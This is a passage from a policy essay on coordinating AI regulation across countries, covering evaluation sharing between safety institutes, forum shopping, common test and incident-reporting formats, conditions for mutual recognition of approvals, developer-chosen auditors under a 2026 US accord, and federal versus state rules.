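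This caution is reasonable. Institutes that cannot compel developers to cooperate depend on their trust, and a developer whose secrets leaked might stop sharing them. A detailed method for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model could also help someone misuse it. Schwab and colleagues summarise a stronger argument by Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, who think meaningful global coordination is blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, and will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

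National security concerns can also stop institutes from exchanging information when they want to. The US order on Fable 5 cut off foreign users regardless of what British testers had found. The Kimi K3 assessment was easier to share, perhaps because the model was Chinese and Moonshot was about to publish its weights anyway.

The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, so it depends less on their goodwill. But it may legally use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, which would make it hard to share that information with British or American authorities.

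Interest in shared evidence extends to China, which was not among the network's founding members. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, calls for coordinated evaluations whose evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". It assessed 24 countries from public information and found particularly evident gaps in the cross-border exchange of risk information. The contributors do not speak for any government, so their agreement is a poor guide to what Beijing would disclose.

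The institutes could do much to discourage forum shopping by publishing which version of a model each of them tested, with what access, and whether the developer had refused or withdrawn access anywhere. This would reveal almost no secrets, and none that would help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. A developer could still choose its evaluator, but regulators and customers elsewhere would know that it had done so.

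### Common tests and reporting formats

If regulators use common testing methods, it is harder for a developer to benefit from a weak test. A lenient decision is also easier to spot, because two authorities that measure the same thing can see whether one has accepted a worse result.

In the EU, technical standards are meant to do much to make member states apply the rules consistently. A system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. However, the standards for high-risk systems are late, and partly for that reason the EU has postponed the rules for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU says it wants the standards on time partly because of the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" between member states. The code of practice for general-purpose models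 has less legal weight, because a developer that signs it is not presumed to comply.

Governments also lack a common format for reporting incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the EU's AI Act with SB 53, a 2025 Californian law on the most advanced models. The Californian duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither category has a direct counterpart in EU law. A developer could therefore have to report an event to Californian authorities but not to EU ones, and officials who compared the two sets of reports might think that the developer's models behave differently in the two places. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

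The reporting format is probably the safest thing to harmonise. A common format leaves each government free to reach its own verdict and helps evaluators find mistakes such as the software fault in the institutes' 2024 maths test.

Sharing the test itself is riskier, because it can entrench a shared mistake. If three institutes use a common test that misses a dangerous ability 10 percent of the time, all three miss it in those same cases. If each institute instead writes its own, cruder test that misses the ability 20 percent of the time, and the tests' errors are independent, all three miss it in only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of cases. Separate tests also produce more false alarms. If every test wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, a harmless model has a 10 percent chance of being flagged by the common test but a 27 percent chance of being flagged by at least one of the three separate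 tests.

Real tests are not fully independent, but the example supports Thurnherr's warning that institutes that avoid all duplication could create a research "monoculture". Thurnherr also worries about lock-in, because a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. A mistake in a legal standard could last even longer, since developers will have spent money to meet it.

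Institutes could limit the danger by agreeing on a common core of tests, which would make their results comparable, and by each keeping some tests of their own private. Developers could not train their models to pass the private tests, and those tests might reveal what the core misses.

### Conditions for recognising another country's approval

Recognition saves the most work and carries the greatest risk, because it extends the effect of a single authority's mistake to every participating country. The experience with medicines and notified bodies suggests five conditions for using it with AI models:

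- The developer discloses every application it has made in a participating country, including refusals and applications it withdrew.
- The approval names the version, safeguards and tools that the authority tested, and lapses if the developer changes them substantially.
- The other authorities receive the full assessment and have a fixed time to object.
- A body that does not depend on the first authority settles objections, its decision binds every country, and the developer cannot avoid it by withdrawing from the country that objected.
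- The first authority must reopen the case if the facts change or the developer misled it.

EU law already includes some of these arrangements, such as the rule against lodging the same application with two notified bodies. The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office reopen a settled case if a company gave it misleading information or broke its promises.

The right to object can do more than any of the other conditions, if the authorities use it. Suppose a developer takes an unsafe model to an authority that wrongly approves half of all such models, and nine other countries must accept the approval. Without a right to object, the model enters all ten markets half the time. If each of the nine reads the assessment and independently spots the problem 30 percent of the time, the chance that none of them objects is 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. The model is then approved without objection only 2 percent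 of the time. If eight of the nine rely on the ninth to read the assessment, that figure rises to 35 percent.

Authorities will also object to some sound models. If each of the nine wrongly objects to 5 percent of them, 37 percent of sound models will face at least one objection. Letting a single objection block a model would therefore block far too many sound ones, so the agreement needs an arbitrator.

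No existing arbitrator could bind both the United States and the EU, let alone China. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and campaigners asked EU leaders in November to support it, Uuk reports. But governments would have to give such a board far more power than they have usually accepted. For now, countries can realistically recognise each other's approvals only within a bloc that already has common institutions. Governments in different blocs could start by recognising each other's individual test results, while still drawing their own conclusions from them.

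### Auditors whom the developer hires

The United States is trying a different approach, in which private auditors do the checking. On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though other accounts list Elon Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

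On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, according to a Semafor report cited in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By the end of the month, each company is due to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

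This arrangement still lets companies choose who judges them, because each selects and pays its own private auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the client. The deadlines make the problem worse. The standards for internal controls are not due until January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), so companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company could ask several firms how they would approach the work and hire the one that proposes the least demanding audit.

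Letting developers choose their auditors has some advantages. Few firms can audit a frontier model, and a developer may show more to an auditor it trusts. An auditor also has reason to protect a valuable reputation, because a scandal at one client could drive away the others. But reputation restrains an auditor only if outsiders eventually learn what it missed, and developers control much of the evidence.

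A developer gains little from a lenient audit now, because the audit doesn't open any market or replace any official approval. That would change if insurers, large customers or foreign regulators accepted the audits in place of their own checks. The White House is also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, developers could gain as much from choosing their auditor as from choosing their regulator.

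The EU's new rule for high-risk systems under the AI Office suggests a remedy, because the provider pays the assessor but the Commission chooses it. The American task force could assign auditors in the same way, for fixed terms, so that a company could not dismiss one after a bad report. It could also require companies to disclose when they replace an auditor or one resigns, and to send each report to the government unedited.

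### Washington and the states

The United States has not settled whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress.

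Companies complain that they face fifty sets of rules, and a national law would solve that problem. But the differences between states don't reward forum shopping much, because a developer that moved from California to Texas would still face California's rules if it wanted Californian customers.

Developers may gain more by changing which level of government decides than by relocating. If Congress replaced state laws with a binding national standard, the United States would decide centrally, much as the EU does, with the same benefits and the same risk that the regulator is weak. If Congress overrode the state laws and left only the voluntary accord, nobody could compel developers to address the risks those laws cover. A company that lobbies for the second outcome is also choosing a lenient regulator.

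The midterm elections of November 2026 have probably made that outcome less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

### Reasons to keep some divergence

A single regulator would remove the reward for choosing a lenient one, but it would also remove the independent checks on its own mistakes. When the US order on Fable 5 made that model unavailable, no other authority could restore it. A wrong clearance could do more harm than a wrong ban, because a central body that cleared a dangerous model would clear it everywhere. Independent reviews are most valuable for new products such as frontier models, because nobody yet knows which test will reveal the problem.

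Governments also need to experiment, since nobody has shown which way of overseeing AI works best. If they all adopted one approach now, they would have nothing to compare it with. They can learn from the differences only if their results are comparable, so a common reporting format would help.

Some differences between national verdicts reflect what people in each country want. Thurnherr argues for more shared standards but accepts that each country may rightly set its own limits for acceptable risk, provided that the countries use the same evidence about how large the risk is. Patients in a country with few doctors have worse alternatives to a medical chatbot, so that country may reasonably accept an error rate that a country with many doctors would reject.

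Europe's response to Grok shows how a common rule can leave room for such differences. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that are meant to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that lack adequate safeguards against doing so. The ban does not apply to pictures that leave intimate parts covered, such as many of the bikini images that caused the scandal, so member states can still decide how to treat those.

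Keeping these differences means that developers have to go through more reviews and small countries have to pay for their own. The case for keeping them is weakest for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities, because one permissive country can undo every other country's refusal.
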